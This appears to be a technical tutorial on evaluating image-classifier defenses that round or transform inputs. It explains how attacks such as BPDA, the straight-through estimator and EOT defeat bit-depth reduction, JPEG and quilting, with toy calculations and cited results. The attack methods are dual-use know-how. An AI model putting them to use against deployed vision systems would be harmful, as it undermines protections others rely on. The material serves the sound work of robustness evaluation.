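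Resizing also changes an image's shape, but it has an exact gradient. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, write common kinds of resizing as multiplication by a fixed matrix M. The chain rule then gives the gradient Mᵀ∇L(z), so the attacker needs no approximation.

### A two-pixel comparison with other attacks

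Four other procedures are easy to confuse with the identity backward pass. An attacker can ignore g and attack f alone, replace g in both passes, differentiate g exactly, or estimate the gradient by querying the defended model.

In a small example, an image has two pixels, x = (0.36, 0.65), and a preprocessor rounds each to the nearest multiple of 0.25 to produce z. The classifier computes the score 2z₁ − z₂ and is correct when the score is below 0.08. The attacker uses the score as the loss, takes steps of α = 0.01, and may change each pixel by at most 0.031. The defended model starts with z = (0.25, 0.75) and a score of −0.25, so it classifies the image correctly.

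The classifier's gradient is (2, −1) everywhere, so the identity backward pass raises the first pixel and lowers the second. After one step, x = (0.37, 0.64), which still rounds to (0.25, 0.75). After the second, x = (0.38, 0.63), which rounds to (0.5, 0.75). The score is now 0.25, and the defended model misclassifies the input.

The table compares this result with the other procedures. Each attack stops when the model it is running gives a wrong answer or when its gradient is zero.

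| Procedure | First gradient | Final image | Defended model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity backward pass | (2, −1) | (0.38, 0.63) | Wrong |
| Attack on f alone | (2, −1) | (0.37, 0.64) | Correct |
| Identity in both passes | (2, −1) | (0.37, 0.64) | Correct |
| Exact gradient of f(g(x)) | (0, 0) | (0.36, 0.65) | Correct |
| Queries 0.01 to each side | (0, 0) | (0.36, 0.65) | Correct |
| Queries 0.02 to each side | (12.5, 0) | (0.38, 0.65) | Wrong |

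### Attacking the classifier alone

The attack on f alone goes in the right direction but stops too early. Without rounding, the score at (0.37, 0.64) is 0.10, which is enough to make f wrong, but rounding undoes both changes. One more step would have worked, but an attacker who never runs g has no reason to take it. In a neural network the directions can also differ, because the gradient of f at x is generally not the same as its gradient at g(x).

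Pintor and colleagues tested attacks with and without BPDA on a classifier behind JPEG compression. The defense's designers had said that they could not attack it directly because JPEG is not differentiable, so they had attacked the bare classifier instead. Three attacks of this kind, tested on 100 images, left the defended model with an accuracy of 51% to 74%. An attack with BPDA reduced it to 1%. The test does not isolate the effect of JPEG, because the model also had an output layer that interfered with gradients, and the BPDA attack approximated both.

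The designers' original attack did worst of the three. Pintor and colleagues say this is because it isn't designed to make the classifier confident in its wrong answer. An image that only just crosses the bare classifier's decision boundary, like (0.37, 0.64) in the example, can easily end up back on the correct side when g changes it.

An attacker can sometimes target the classifier f alone and account for the preprocessor g afterward. Sitawarin and colleagues first find an adversarial image z in the classifier's input space, then search for the image closest to the original among those that g maps exactly to z. This works for cropping and resizing, but not directly for rounding, because an ordinary attack produces a z with values that rounding cannot output.

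### Replacing the component in both passes

Using the identity in both passes removes g from the computation, which is the same as attacking f alone. If a smooth or learned surrogate ĝ replaces g in both passes, the classifier receives ĝ(x), which is usually closer to g(x) than x is. The attack then searches for errors of f(ĝ(x)). Small differences between ĝ(x) and g(x) can matter because small changes to an image can mislead these classifiers.

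Athalye and colleagues report that using a surrogate for the defense in both passes was completely ineffective against PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to move each image toward more probable ones. Against thermometer encoding, it was many times less effective than using the surrogate in the backward pass alone. They give no figures, so the size of the difference is unclear. The difference also depends on the surrogate. One based on a cubic function succeeds against JPEG compression even when used in both passes.

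### Differentiating exactly

The exact gradient is zero in the example, as it is for any rounding step. It can work well if g is smooth, so an evaluator should check the gradient before replacing it. Pintor and colleagues automate this check by computing the gradient on ten images. They recommend BPDA if any of the gradients is zero or if the computation returns an error.

### Estimating the gradient from queries

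An attacker who can see only the defended model's outputs can estimate a gradient by changing one input value at a time. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, give the formula used by an attack called Zeroth Order Optimization:

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ (L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

Here L is the loss of the whole defended model, h is a small number, and eᵢ is the vector with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. The estimate needs two queries per input value, or 6,144 queries in total for a CIFAR-10 image. The identity backward pass needs one forward and one backward pass, but it requires access to the classifier's weights.

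Rounding can make this method fail too. In the example, queries 0.01 to each side of the starting image all round to the same z, so the estimate is zero. At h = 0.02, the queries for the first pixel fall on different sides of its threshold, and the estimate is (0.25 − (−0.25)) / 0.04 = 12.5. The second pixel is 0.025 from its threshold, so its estimate is still zero. The attack still succeeds because changing the first pixel is enough. One of the queries, at (0.38, 0.65), is already an adversarial example.

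Sitawarin and colleagues found the same problem in attacks that use only the model's final label. Many nearby inputs become identical after preprocessing, so querying them gives the attacker no new information. One such attack had to change images by an average Euclidean distance of 3.7 to fool an ImageNet classifier without preprocessing. Adding a preprocessing step such as resizing or compression raised the average to as much as 28.5. Tuning the attack or running it for longer did not solve the problem.

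For rounding and JPEG, one attack combines queries with the idea behind BPDA. The attacker first works out which preprocessor the system uses, often within a few hundred queries. The attacker then uses more queries to estimate the classifier's gradient at the preprocessed image, and multiplies this estimate by the Jacobian of a differentiable version of the preprocessor.

### How many steps to run

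BPDA often needs more iterations than an attack with exact gradients because its gradients are approximate. Athalye and colleagues used 100 to 10,000 iterations, depending on how many each attack needed to converge. The advertorch tutorial uses 40 steps of size 0.01 against an undefended digit classifier and 1,000 steps of size 0.005 against the defended one, with a perturbation budget of 0.15 for both.

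The number of attack steps varies widely across recent evaluations. *QCLR* (2026), which uses quantization to protect a system that recognizes human actions from skeleton data, runs PGD with straight-through estimators for 300 iterations. The steps are small but can add up to four times the budget of 0.01. *PurSAMERE* (2026) attacks a purifier with both 20 and 200 steps, and explains that enough steps are needed because the gradient is approximate. The *DIGN* evaluation uses only 20 steps.

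The right number of steps depends on the defense, so an evaluator has to check whether the attack has converged. Pintor and colleagues track the best loss found so far. If the last ten iterations account for at least 1% of the total improvement in that loss, they treat the attack as unfinished and increase the number of steps or the step size.

### Scoring on the real forward pass

Robust accuracy describes the defended model f(g(x)), so an image counts as an adversarial example only if that model misclassifies it. An error by f(x) or f(ĝ(x)) is not enough, and an image that f classifies correctly may be misclassified after preprocessing. Wiyatno and colleagues add that the attack needs the real forward pass to obtain true loss values.

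The evaluator should score the image after every step and keep the best one, because later steps can undo a success. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries returned the last image even if an earlier one had succeeded. When they repeated the original evaluation of a defense based on random image transformations, the attack had found and then discarded an adversarial example for 33% of the images.

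The final evaluation should include every part of the defense, even if the attack simplified some of it. The audio study attacks each defense through that defense's own forward pass. The study's own defense first checks whether a recording needs purifying, and the attack includes that check at every step. The attack on *DIGN* turns off the defense's random noise during the search but scores the final image with the noise on, which gives a robust accuracy of 75.81% on CIFAR-10. This attack runs for only 20 steps and keeps the last image, so a longer search that kept the best image might find more errors. A separate attack that used only the model's scores, with up to 5,000 queries per image, gave a robust accuracy of 75.69%.

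## Does closeness to the identity justify using its derivative?

The identity backward pass uses a derivative that the preprocessor does not have. Athalye and colleagues justify it by noting that designers build g so that g(x) ≈ x, and they conclude that its derivative is approximately the identity's. Written out in full, the argument has three steps:

1. The output g(x) is close to x.
2. The Jacobian of g is therefore close to the identity matrix.
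3. The classifier's gradient at g(x) therefore points uphill on the real loss L(g(x)).

Step 2 is false for rounding, whose Jacobian is zero. The attack often works anyway, so some weaker claim must suffice. Athalye and colleagues do not derive one. They describe the gradient as imperfect but useful when averaged over many iterations. The bounds and worked examples below are original, except where a source is cited.

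### Close values do not imply close derivatives

Rounding to 8 bits moves a pixel value by at most half of 1/255, or about 0.002. Rounding to 16 bits moves it by less than 0.00001. In both cases the derivative is zero except at the jumps, so bringing g closer to the identity does not bring its derivative closer to 1.

A derivative can also be nonzero and misleading. The smooth function g(x) = x + 0.001 · sin(5000x) stays within 0.001 of x, but its derivative, 1 + 5 · cos(5000x), ranges from −4 to 6. Where the derivative is negative, an attacker who uses the exact gradient moves the pixel the wrong way. Raising x by 0.031 spans about 25 periods of the sine term and raises the output by 0.029 to 0.033, wherever x starts, so the identity's derivative is more useful than the exact one for a step of this size.

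Closeness to the identity is not necessary either. A preprocessor that brightens every pixel by 0.2 changes an image visibly, but its Jacobian is exactly the identity matrix as long as no value reaches the top of the scale.

### A bound on the response to a larger change

An attacker with a budget of 8/255 needs to know how g responds to a change of about that size, not its slope at a single point. Suppose g never changes a value by more than δ. If a pixel value moves from x to x + h, the output changes by

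g(x + h) − g(x) = h + [g(x + h) − (x + h)] − [g(x) − x]

Each bracket is at most δ in size, so the response differs from h by at most 2δ, a relative error of at most 2δ/h.

For rounding, δ is half the gap between levels, so 2δ is the whole gap. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2018) defines rounding to k levels with a gap of 1/(k − 1). With b bits there are 2ᵇ levels, which gives the following bounds for h = 8/255. The last column assumes that pixel values are spread evenly between levels.

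| Bits | Gap between levels | Largest relative error, 2δ/h | Share of values that change level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.004 | 12.5% | 100% |
| 6 | 0.016 | 51% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.032 | 103% | 97% |
| 4 | 0.067 | 213% | 47% |
| 3 | 0.143 | 455% | 22% |
| 1 | 1 | 3,188% | 3% |

When the bound is below 100%, every pixel value must move in the intended direction. At 8 bits, it moves by at least 87.5% of the intended amount. The actual error is zero here, because a push of 8/255 is exactly eight 8-bit steps. At 3 bits, the bound is uninformative, and the same push (about 0.031) may leave a value unchanged or move it by 0.143.

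The bound also fixes step 3 for a linear classifier. If the loss is Σ wᵢzᵢ, moving each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the loss by ε · Σ|wᵢ| without g and by at least (ε − 2δ) · Σ|wᵢ| with g. A neural network is only roughly linear over such distances, but that also limits gradient attacks on undefended networks.

### Averaging over many pixels

The identity can still be right on average when the bound is useless. With 3-bit rounding, the levels are 1/7 apart. A push of 8/255 carries a value across a threshold only if the value starts within 8/255 of it. If values are spread evenly between thresholds, this is true of (8/255) ÷ (1/7) = 56/255 of them, or about 22%. The rounded output jumps by 1/7 for these values and stays the same for the rest. The average change is therefore 56/255 × 1/7 = 8/255, exactly the size of the push.

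A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so about 675 of them jump. For a linear classifier whose weights all have size m, the push would raise the loss by about 96m without rounding. With rounding, the average increase is the same, and its standard deviation is about 3.3m if the values' positions between thresholds are independent. The error for the whole image is therefore typically about 3%, although it can reach 455% for a single value.

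Neighboring pixels in real images are not independent, which makes the average less reliable. Suppose an image consists of 48 flat patches, each with 64 equal values that the attacker pushes in the same direction. The values in each patch then either all jump or all stay the same, and the typical error rises to 27%.

Engineers produce the same average on purpose through dithering, adding random noise to a signal before quantizing it. If the noise is uniform, centered on zero, and as wide as the gap between levels, the expected output equals the input. In the earlier example, the pixel is at x = 0.36 and the levels are a quarter apart. Noise between −0.125 and 0.125 pushes the pixel past the threshold at 0.375 in 44% of draws, so the average output is 0.56 × 0.25 + 0.44 × 0.5 = 0.36.

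*Improving the Straight-Through Estimator with Zeroth-Order Information* (Yang and Aamodt, 2025) uses this result to interpret the straight-through estimator. A derivative of 1 is exact for rounding averaged over this noise, although it is wrong for rounding itself.

An attack on ordinary rounding adds no noise, so it depends on the spread of pixel values instead. A defense could add the noise itself by using a scheme studied in *Universally Quantized Neural Compression* (Agustsson and Theis, 2020), which subtracts a random offset before rounding and adds it back afterward. The output has the same distribution as the input plus uniform noise, and the derivative of x plus noise is 1. If the offset were independent for each value, averaging the identity backward pass over many draws would give the true gradient of the average loss.

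### When the loss bends between levels

The averaging argument shows that g behaves like the identity on average, but the attacker wants to raise the loss, which may not be linear in g's output. Agustsson and Theis give a formula that covers this case. If U is uniform noise between −0.5 and 0.5, then for a function q that need not be differentiable,

d/dy E[q(y + U)] = q(y + 0.5) − q(y − 0.5)

When the rounding levels are Δ apart, the slope of the noise-averaged loss is the difference between the losses at the two levels on either side of x, divided by Δ. The identity backward pass instead uses the slope of the loss at one of those levels.

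The two slopes agree if the loss is linear between the levels, but otherwise they can have opposite signs. Suppose x = 0.36 rounds to z = 0.25, the next level is 0.5, and the loss is (z − 0.35)². The slope at z = 0.25 is −0.2, so an attack using the identity backward pass lowers x to increase the loss, but z stays at 0.25 as long as x stays within the budget. The loss is 0.01 at the lower level and 0.0225 at the upper one, so the averaged slope is +0.05, and raising x by 0.02 would more than double the loss by moving z to 0.5.

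The loss can curve more between levels when rounding is coarser. Yang and Aamodt note that the estimator also works poorly in low-precision training.

### When pixel values cluster

The averaging argument also fails if few pixel values lie near a threshold. Most pixels in MNIST's handwritten digits are nearly black or nearly white. Rounding to two levels puts the only threshold at 0.5, so with a budget of 0.3, a value can cross it only if it starts between 0.2 and 0.8. Pushing a black pixel by 0.3 doesn't change its rounded value, so the average change over many black pixels is also 0.

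In this case, there are few adversarial examples for the attack to find. Chen and colleagues used the separation between clusters to certify a minimum accuracy on MNIST against any attack within the perturbation budget. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 do not form well-separated clusters, and discretization did not substantially improve robustness there.

### How accurate the direction has to be

An attacker does not need an accurate gradient, because a small step d raises a smoothed version of the real loss whenever d has a positive inner product with the smoothed loss's gradient. Yin and colleagues used the same kind of criterion for training, where it did not guarantee convergence.

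Two papers on attacks that estimate gradients from queries measured how much error a one-step attack can tolerate. *Prior Convictions* (2018) gave a random 20% of the values the sign of the true gradient and the rest a random sign. One step in this direction fooled the classifier on more than 60% of images. Random signs are right half the time, so about 60% of all the signs were right. In the linear example above, such a step would raise the loss by about 19m on average, a fifth of the full 96m, with a standard deviation of about 1.6m.

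Getting the largest derivatives right helps more. An experiment in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) set the signs correctly for the 30% of values with the largest derivatives, and randomly for the rest. One step using these signs made networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet misclassify about 70% of images.

The wrong signs in both experiments were random, so their effects mostly canceled. A preprocessor's errors can be systematic and add up, in which case 60% correct signs may not be enough.

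Errors can also cancel over many iterations, as Athalye and colleagues suggest, but only if z changes. With 3-bit rounding and steps of 2/255, about 170 of the 3,072 values jump at each step, so the attacker gets each gradient at a new point. If no value jumps, the next gradient is identical to the last, so the steps still add up in x but their errors don't cancel.

### An ideal purifier

A hypothetical purifier could map every image within the attack budget of a clean image back to that clean image. For ε = 8/255, it would change each value of an attacker's image by at most 0.031, whereas 3-bit rounding can change a value by 0.071. The purifier would therefore be closer to the identity, yet no attack on it could work, because the classifier would always receive the clean image and make only the mistakes it makes without an attacker.

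The identity backward pass still produces a nonzero gradient, which is the classifier's gradient at the clean image. The attacker follows it to the edge of the budget without ever changing z, and the search fails because no adversarial example exists.

Rounding to two levels is an ideal purifier for images that contain only pure black and pure white, at any budget below 0.5. For more varied images, Chen and colleagues describe a trade-off. Keeping the classifier accurate requires many closely spaced levels, but then small changes can move a pixel to the next level. No purifier can be ideal if two clean images from different classes are so close that one perturbed image is within the budget of both.

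PixelDefend's output also stays close to its input, because PixelDefend searches only within a fixed distance of the input. Athalye and colleagues still used BPDA to reduce a defended classifier's accuracy from 95% to 9%, so the distance between g(x) and x does not determine whether a defense is robust.

### Close to the identity on natural images only

Designers usually check that g preserves clean images, but an attacker runs g on images that have been perturbed. Suppose a dataset consists of grayscale photographs stored in color format, so each pixel has equal red, green and blue values. A preprocessor that replaces the three values with their mean is exactly the identity on this dataset.

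Suppose the loss for one pixel is 3R − G − B, where R, G and B are the values that the classifier receives. The identity backward pass raises the input's red value and lowers its green and blue values. If each changes by the full budget of 0.03, their mean falls by 0.01. R, G and B all equal this mean, so the loss equals it too and also falls by 0.01, which improves the classifier's answer.

The exact gradient of the defended loss does give a working direction. It is 1/3 for each color, and raising all three values by 0.03 raises the loss by 0.03. The identity attack would not find this direction with more steps, because the classifier's gradient is the same everywhere. A denoiser that has learned to reproduce natural images might cause the same problem, since its behavior on clean images does not determine how it treats a perturbation.

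### A filter that removes what the gradient favors

Suppose a filter replaces each pair of neighboring pixels with their mean, which removes the finest detail. Suppose also the classifier's gradient alternates between 1.1 and −0.9 from pixel to pixel. An attack using the identity backward pass raises one pixel in each pair and lowers the other by the same amount. The filter cancels the two changes, so z stays the same at every step.

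The exact gradient through the filter is 0.1 for every pixel, the mean of 1.1 and −0.9. An attacker who raises every pixel by ε therefore gets a tenth of the increase in loss available without the filter. The filter does weaken the attack, but the identity backward pass would make it look as if the filter stops the attack completely. A filter like this is differentiable, so the attacker can use its exact gradient instead.

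### Distance compared with response

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*, treat g(x) ≈ x as the assumption that a defender should break. They measured how far several preprocessors move an image, then attacked each with the identity backward pass. They tried to make the classifier assign a chosen wrong label to each of 100 ImageNet photographs, with a root-mean-square perturbation of up to 0.05. The table shows results after 50 rounds.

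| Preprocessor | Distance from input | Accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel deflection (moves a few pixels, then denoises) | 0.015 | Below 5% | Above 90% |
| Total variance minimization (a smoothing method) | 0.034 | Below 5% | Above 90% |
| SHIELD (JPEG at varying strengths) | 0.041 | Below 5% | Above 90% |
| Bit-depth reduction | 0.071 | Below 5% | Above 90% |
| Feature Distillation (JPEG with a modified quantization table) | 0.134 | About 40% | Below 20% |
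| Random resizing and padding | 0.227 | About 70% | About 0% |

The identity attack did worse against preprocessors farther from the identity, which is consistent with the closeness argument. But random resizing, the most distant preprocessor in the table, was not robust. When Qiu and colleagues combined BPDA with EOT, using 30 random draws per step, accuracy behind random resizing fell below 20% after 20 rounds, and after 50 rounds the model gave every image the attack's chosen label.

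Distance is a poor guide for resizing because it compares values at the same position. Shifting an image by one pixel can therefore move it far from the original by this measure, even though the picture is the same. Using the identity's derivative for this shift also assigns each entry of the classifier's gradient to the wrong pixel, whereas the exact gradient of the shift moves each entry back to the correct pixel.

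An evaluator can measure the response directly by running g before and after the attacker's move h. With v as the classifier's gradient at g(x), the relative response is

v · (g(x + h) − g(x)) / (v · h)

A value of 1 means the move affects the classifier's loss as much as it would if g were the identity, to a linear approximation. A value of 0 means the move has no effect, and a negative value means it lowers the loss. The next table applies the formula to the examples above, using the full move the identity attack would make. The last column assumes that the classifier itself is fragile.

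| Preprocessor | Largest change to a value | Relative response | Can another attack work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit rounding | 0.002 | 1 | Yes |
| 3-bit rounding, values spread evenly | 0.071 | About 1 | Yes |
| Ideal purifier | 0.031 | 0 | No |
| Mean of red, green and blue, on perturbed gray images | 0.04 | −0.07 | Yes |
| Mean of neighboring pixels, on perturbed flat images | 0.031 | 0 | Yes, but weaker |

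How useful the identity's derivative is depends on how g responds to changes of size ε. The distance between g and the identity determines this response only if that distance is much smaller than ε. A response of 1 is a good reason to expect the attack to work. A response of 0 is harder to interpret, because both the ideal purifier and the filter produce it.

### Why a success proves more than a failure

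The closeness argument only explains why the search is likely to succeed. A misclassification by the real model is still valid even if the attacker found it with a badly wrong gradient or by guessing.

A failed search could mean that no adversarial example exists, as with the ideal purifier. It could also mean that g canceled the attacker's changes, that the gradient had the wrong sign, or that the attacker stopped too early.

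Qiu and colleagues' own defense shows how much a failed search can miss. It applies Feature Distillation and then randomly stretches and compresses parts of the image. They attacked it with BPDA and EOT until the perturbation reached its limit. The attack produced the chosen label for only 7% of images, and accuracy was 58%.

They then tried a second attack that computed averaged gradients through the random distortion, ignored the compression, and tested each candidate image on the full defense. It succeeded on 40% of images after 50 rounds and on 90% after 10,000, when accuracy was down to 8%. The first attack had therefore missed adversarial examples that existed. The second probably found them because differentiating the distortion accounts for where each pixel has moved, which the identity does not.

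Qiu and colleagues consider the second attack impractical because 10,000 rounds took almost 20 hours. Athalye and colleagues argue that a threat model should not limit an attacker to fewer than several thousand iterations, since making an attack slower does not make a model more robust. When Qiu and colleagues applied Feature Distillation three times instead of once, the second attack's success rate stayed below 50% for all 10,000 rounds. This result, too, shows only the limits of the attack they tried, and a better attack might succeed more often.

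Defense-GAN, which Athalye and colleagues only partially circumvented, leaves the same uncertainty. It replaces each input with the closest digit it can find among the outputs of a generative model of handwritten digits. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples that the generative model could produce, with an average distortion only 1.46 times what was needed to fool the undefended classifier. A perfect search would return these images unchanged, so they would fool the defended model.

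The real search is imperfect and changed the images enough that they were no longer adversarial. Athalye and colleagues attacked the real defense with BPDA, which left its accuracy at 55%. The attack cannot show how much of that accuracy comes from robustness and how much from poor gradients.

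## Quantized pixels and quantized activations

Rounding pixel values is one of the simplest ways to block a gradient, and designers have used it alone and inside larger defenses. Some networks also round their activations, the values passed between layers, usually to save memory and computation. An attack needs a substitute derivative for each rounding step, which means one for a rounded image and one for every rounded layer.

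### Bit-depth reduction

A standard digital image stores each value with 8 bits, which gives 256 levels. Bit-depth reduction keeps only b bits, or k = 2ᵇ levels. A value x between 0 and 1 becomes

g(x) = ⌊(k − 1)x + 0.5⌋ / (k − 1)

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. With 3 bits, the levels are 1/7 apart, and both 0.30 and 0.33 become 2/7.

In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) argue that common bit depths give a classifier irrelevant detail. They expected that removing it would leave an attacker fewer opportunities without harming accuracy. In the example, an attacker who raises a value from 0.30 to 0.33 doesn't change what the classifier receives, which is the effect they hoped for.

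Near a threshold, rounding enlarges a small change instead of erasing it. Raising a value from 0.35 to 0.36 moves the output from 2/7 to 3/7, so a change of 0.01 becomes a change of 0.143. If values are spread evenly between thresholds, the enlarged and erased changes cancel on average, so the attacker loses nothing.

### Feature squeezing

Xu and colleagues also built a detector that runs the classifier on three versions of an image: the original, a version rounded to fewer bits, and a version smoothed by a median filter. Rounding is meant to remove small changes to many pixels, and the filter is meant to remove large changes to a few. For each pair of versions, the detector adds up the differences between their class probabilities, and it flags the image if any total exceeds a threshold. It was 99.74% accurate on a mix of clean and adversarial images, but the attacks in that test were made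 without taking the defense into account.

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked the rounding step by leaving it out of the gradient. Their optimizer looked for a misclassified image as close as possible to the original. After each step, they rounded the image and checked whether the classifier got it wrong. They repeated the search from several random starting points and kept the successful image closest to the original. Their method resembles the identity backward pass, but it computes the classifier's gradient at the unrounded image x instead of the rounded image g(x).

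The attack on the full detector was similar. The optimizer used gradients from the original and smoothed versions, while the rounded version counted only toward the detector's score. The table shows the average Euclidean distance between the original images and the adversarial examples.

| Dataset | Defense | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 1.38 |
| MNIST | Rounding to 2 bits | 1.69 |
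| MNIST | Rounding to 1 bit | 3.86 |
| MNIST | Full detector with 1-bit rounding | 4.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 0.214 |
| CIFAR-10 | Rounding to 3 bits | 0.945 |
| CIFAR-10 | Full detector with 3-bit rounding | 0.601 |

The attacks succeeded on 99% of images for 2-bit rounding and on all images in the other cases. Because the attacks had no fixed limit on perturbation size, the distances are more informative than the success rates. On CIFAR-10, a distance of 0.945 is a root-mean-square change of about 4/255 per value, which He and colleagues describe as imperceptible.

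The CIFAR-10 results also suggest that the attack on rounding alone missed closer adversarial examples. The detector accepts an image only if all three versions get similar probabilities, so an image that passes with a confident wrong answer must also fool the classifier after rounding. Yet the images that fooled the full detector were closer to the originals, at an average distance of 0.601, than those that only had to fool the classifier after rounding. The fourfold increase from 0.214 to 0.945 therefore probably overstates how much protection rounding gives.

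The median filter needed no substitute derivative. He and colleagues included it in the model and differentiated through it. The filter sizes they tested on CIFAR-10 and recommended for MNIST did not increase the distance.

### Five transformations on ImageNet

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, tested five preprocessors on ImageNet photographs:

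- Cropping and rescaling takes 30 random crops, enlarges each to full size, and averages the classifier's predictions.
- Bit-depth reduction rounds each value to 3 bits.
- JPEG compression uses quality level 75 out of 100.
- Total variance minimization drops about half of the pixels at random, then rebuilds a smooth image that fits the remaining ones.
- Image quilting replaces small patches of the image with similar patches from a database of one million, all taken from clean images.

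Quilting is a form of rounding in which the levels are whole patches. Some experiments always used the nearest patch, and others used one picked at random from the ten nearest.

Guo and colleagues measured the size of a perturbation as its Euclidean length divided by that of the original image. In their stronger threat model, called gray-box, the attacker knows the classifier's weights but not the transformation. In the black-box setting, the attacker builds adversarial examples on a different network and hopes they transfer.

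Transforming the images helped even without retraining the classifier. Four standard attacks succeeded on nearly all untransformed images, although the one-step attack did slightly worse. The classifier correctly labeled 40–60% of attacked images with cropping and 30–40% with total variance minimization or quilting, compared with 76% of clean, untransformed images.

The researchers then trained classifiers on transformed images. In the black-box setting, quilting stopped 80–90% of attacks, even at a relative distance of nearly 0.08. The next table shows accuracy in the gray-box setting at a relative distance of 0.06.

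| Attack | Cropping | Total variance minimization | Quilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.41% | 66.29% | 69.66% |
| One gradient-sign step | 49.52% | 31.37% | 39.55% |
| Repeated gradient-sign steps | 43.89% | 40.99% | 33.22% |
| DeepFool (steps toward an estimated decision boundary) | 44.92% | 44.69% | 34.54% |
| Carlini–Wagner (an optimizer that also limits distance) | 41.06% | 48.41% | 30.51% |

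Bit-depth reduction and JPEG were weak in this setting. Guo and colleagues concluded that a strong transformation should be non-differentiable and random, and that randomness seemed particularly important. They expected median filters to be weak because an attacker can backpropagate through them.

However, these were all attacks on f alone, which ignore the transformation.

### The attack on the input transformations

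Athalye and colleagues attacked these transformations in the white-box setting, choosing a method for each according to what was blocking the gradient.

| Transformation | Non-differentiable | Random | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping and rescaling | No | Yes | EOT |
| Bit-depth reduction | Yes | No | Identity backward pass |
| JPEG compression | Yes | No | Identity backward pass |
| Total variance minimization | Yes | Yes | BPDA and EOT |
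| Image quilting | Yes | Yes | BPDA and EOT |

They first reproduced the original result on a different classifier, InceptionV3. The strongest defenses kept more than 60% accuracy at a relative distance of 0.01 against the attacks that Guo and colleagues had used. The new attack, which targeted a randomly chosen wrong label for each image, succeeded every time against the strongest defense and reduced its accuracy to 0%.

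Athalye and colleagues give two different perturbation budgets for this result. Their summary table lists a root-mean-square perturbation of 0.005, while the text gives 0.05 and a relative distance of 0.01. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so an image's root-mean-square value is at most 1, and a relative distance of 0.01 allows a root-mean-square perturbation of at most 0.01. This rules out 0.05, while 0.005 fits an image with a root-mean-square value of 0.5. The attack therefore needed only about a sixth of the relative distance used in the gray-box table.

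The identity only roughly approximates these transformations on any single draw. For example, total variance minimization ignores the dropped pixels, but the identity's derivative treats every pixel as though it reached the classifier. EOT averages over many draws, and each pixel reaches the classifier in some of them.

Athalye and colleagues note that the defense may be stronger against an attacker who lacks complete information about the quilting process.

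### Levels fitted to the data

Evenly spaced levels can merge colors that a classifier needs to tell apart. Chen and colleagues give an example with one-pixel images, where one class has values near 0.6 and the other near 1. Rounding to 0 or 1 turns both classes into 1. A better choice of levels would keep the classes separate, so the researchers tested whether fitting the levels to the data also makes the defense stronger.

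Their method takes the most common color in the training images as its first codeword, removes all colors within a set distance of it, and repeats until it has k codewords. The preprocessor then replaces each pixel with the nearest codeword. To attack it, they used BPDA with a smooth surrogate, which for a single value x and levels c₁, …, cₖ is

ĝ(x) = Σ cₜ e^(−α|x − cₜ|) / Σ e^(−α|x − cₜ|)

This is an average of the levels that gives more weight to those near x. As α grows, it approaches ordinary rounding.

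For evenly spaced levels, PGD takes the same step with this surrogate as with the identity. Raising x shifts weight toward the higher levels, so the derivative of ĝ is positive. Multiplying each component of the classifier's gradient by a positive number doesn't change its sign, and the signs determine the PGD step. The steps can differ for color codewords, because the three color channels of a pixel then affect one another.

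The table shows the accuracy of ordinarily trained classifiers with and without an attack. GTSRB contains images of German traffic signs, and Fashion-MNIST contains small grayscale images of clothing. The evenly spaced version uses 2 levels per value on the two grayscale datasets and 8 on the others. The learned version uses 2 codewords on the grayscale datasets and 300 on the others.

| Dataset | Budget ε | No rounding | Even levels | Learned codewords |
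|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.17% / 0.00% | 98.76% / 75.39% | 98.81% / 75.35% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 91.18% / 0.00% | 77.18% / 38.07% | 77.18% / 38.07% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 95.01% / 4.20% | 83.66% / 9.12% | 91.30% / 7.60% |
| GTSRB | 8/255 | 97.35% / 7.83% | 95.06% / 18.28% | 96.80% / 16.22% |
| ImageNet | 1/255 | 94.50% / 27.50% | 88.10% / 30.80% | 89.30% / 34.80% |

Rounding helps a great deal on MNIST, but learned codewords are no better there than evenly spaced levels. On Fashion-MNIST, codewords from a standard clustering algorithm did better than evenly spaced levels, raising accuracy under attack to 48.44%. The gains on the three color datasets are small. The ImageNet figures are the least reliable because that attack took only one step.

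Retraining the CIFAR-10 classifier on images rounded to 8 levels raised its accuracy under attack to 28.13%, though at a perturbation budget of only 2/255. Using 300 codewords raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier at 8/255 only from 45.50% to 46.90%.

Chen and colleagues explain the difference by how many pixels an attacker can move to another codeword. In the median MNIST image, the attacker could move about 47 of 784 pixels, because few lie near the threshold. In the median CIFAR-10 image, the attacker could produce about 300²⁷⁶ different rounded images.

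Better codewords cannot always avoid the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Suppose the values from 0 to 1 are divided into many narrow stripes that alternate between two classes. If there are far fewer codewords than stripes, each codeword covers both classes, which limits accuracy. Using about as many codewords as stripes can separate the classes, but then a small change moves a value from one codeword to the next, which reduces robustness.

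To certify a minimum accuracy on MNIST, the researchers listed the codewords each pixel could reach within the budget and checked the classifier on every combination. At ε = 0.1, they proved that no attack could succeed on 96.43% of 10,000 test images. At ε = 0.3, they certified only 4.31%, mostly because there were too many combinations to check. The 75% accuracy measured at that budget is therefore only an upper bound.

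### Binarized classifiers that seemed robust

Binarizing a classifier's weights does not shatter its gradient, because the weights are constants during an attack and the attacker can still differentiate the network with respect to the image. Binary neuron outputs, however, need a substitute derivative, which the straight-through estimator from training can provide.

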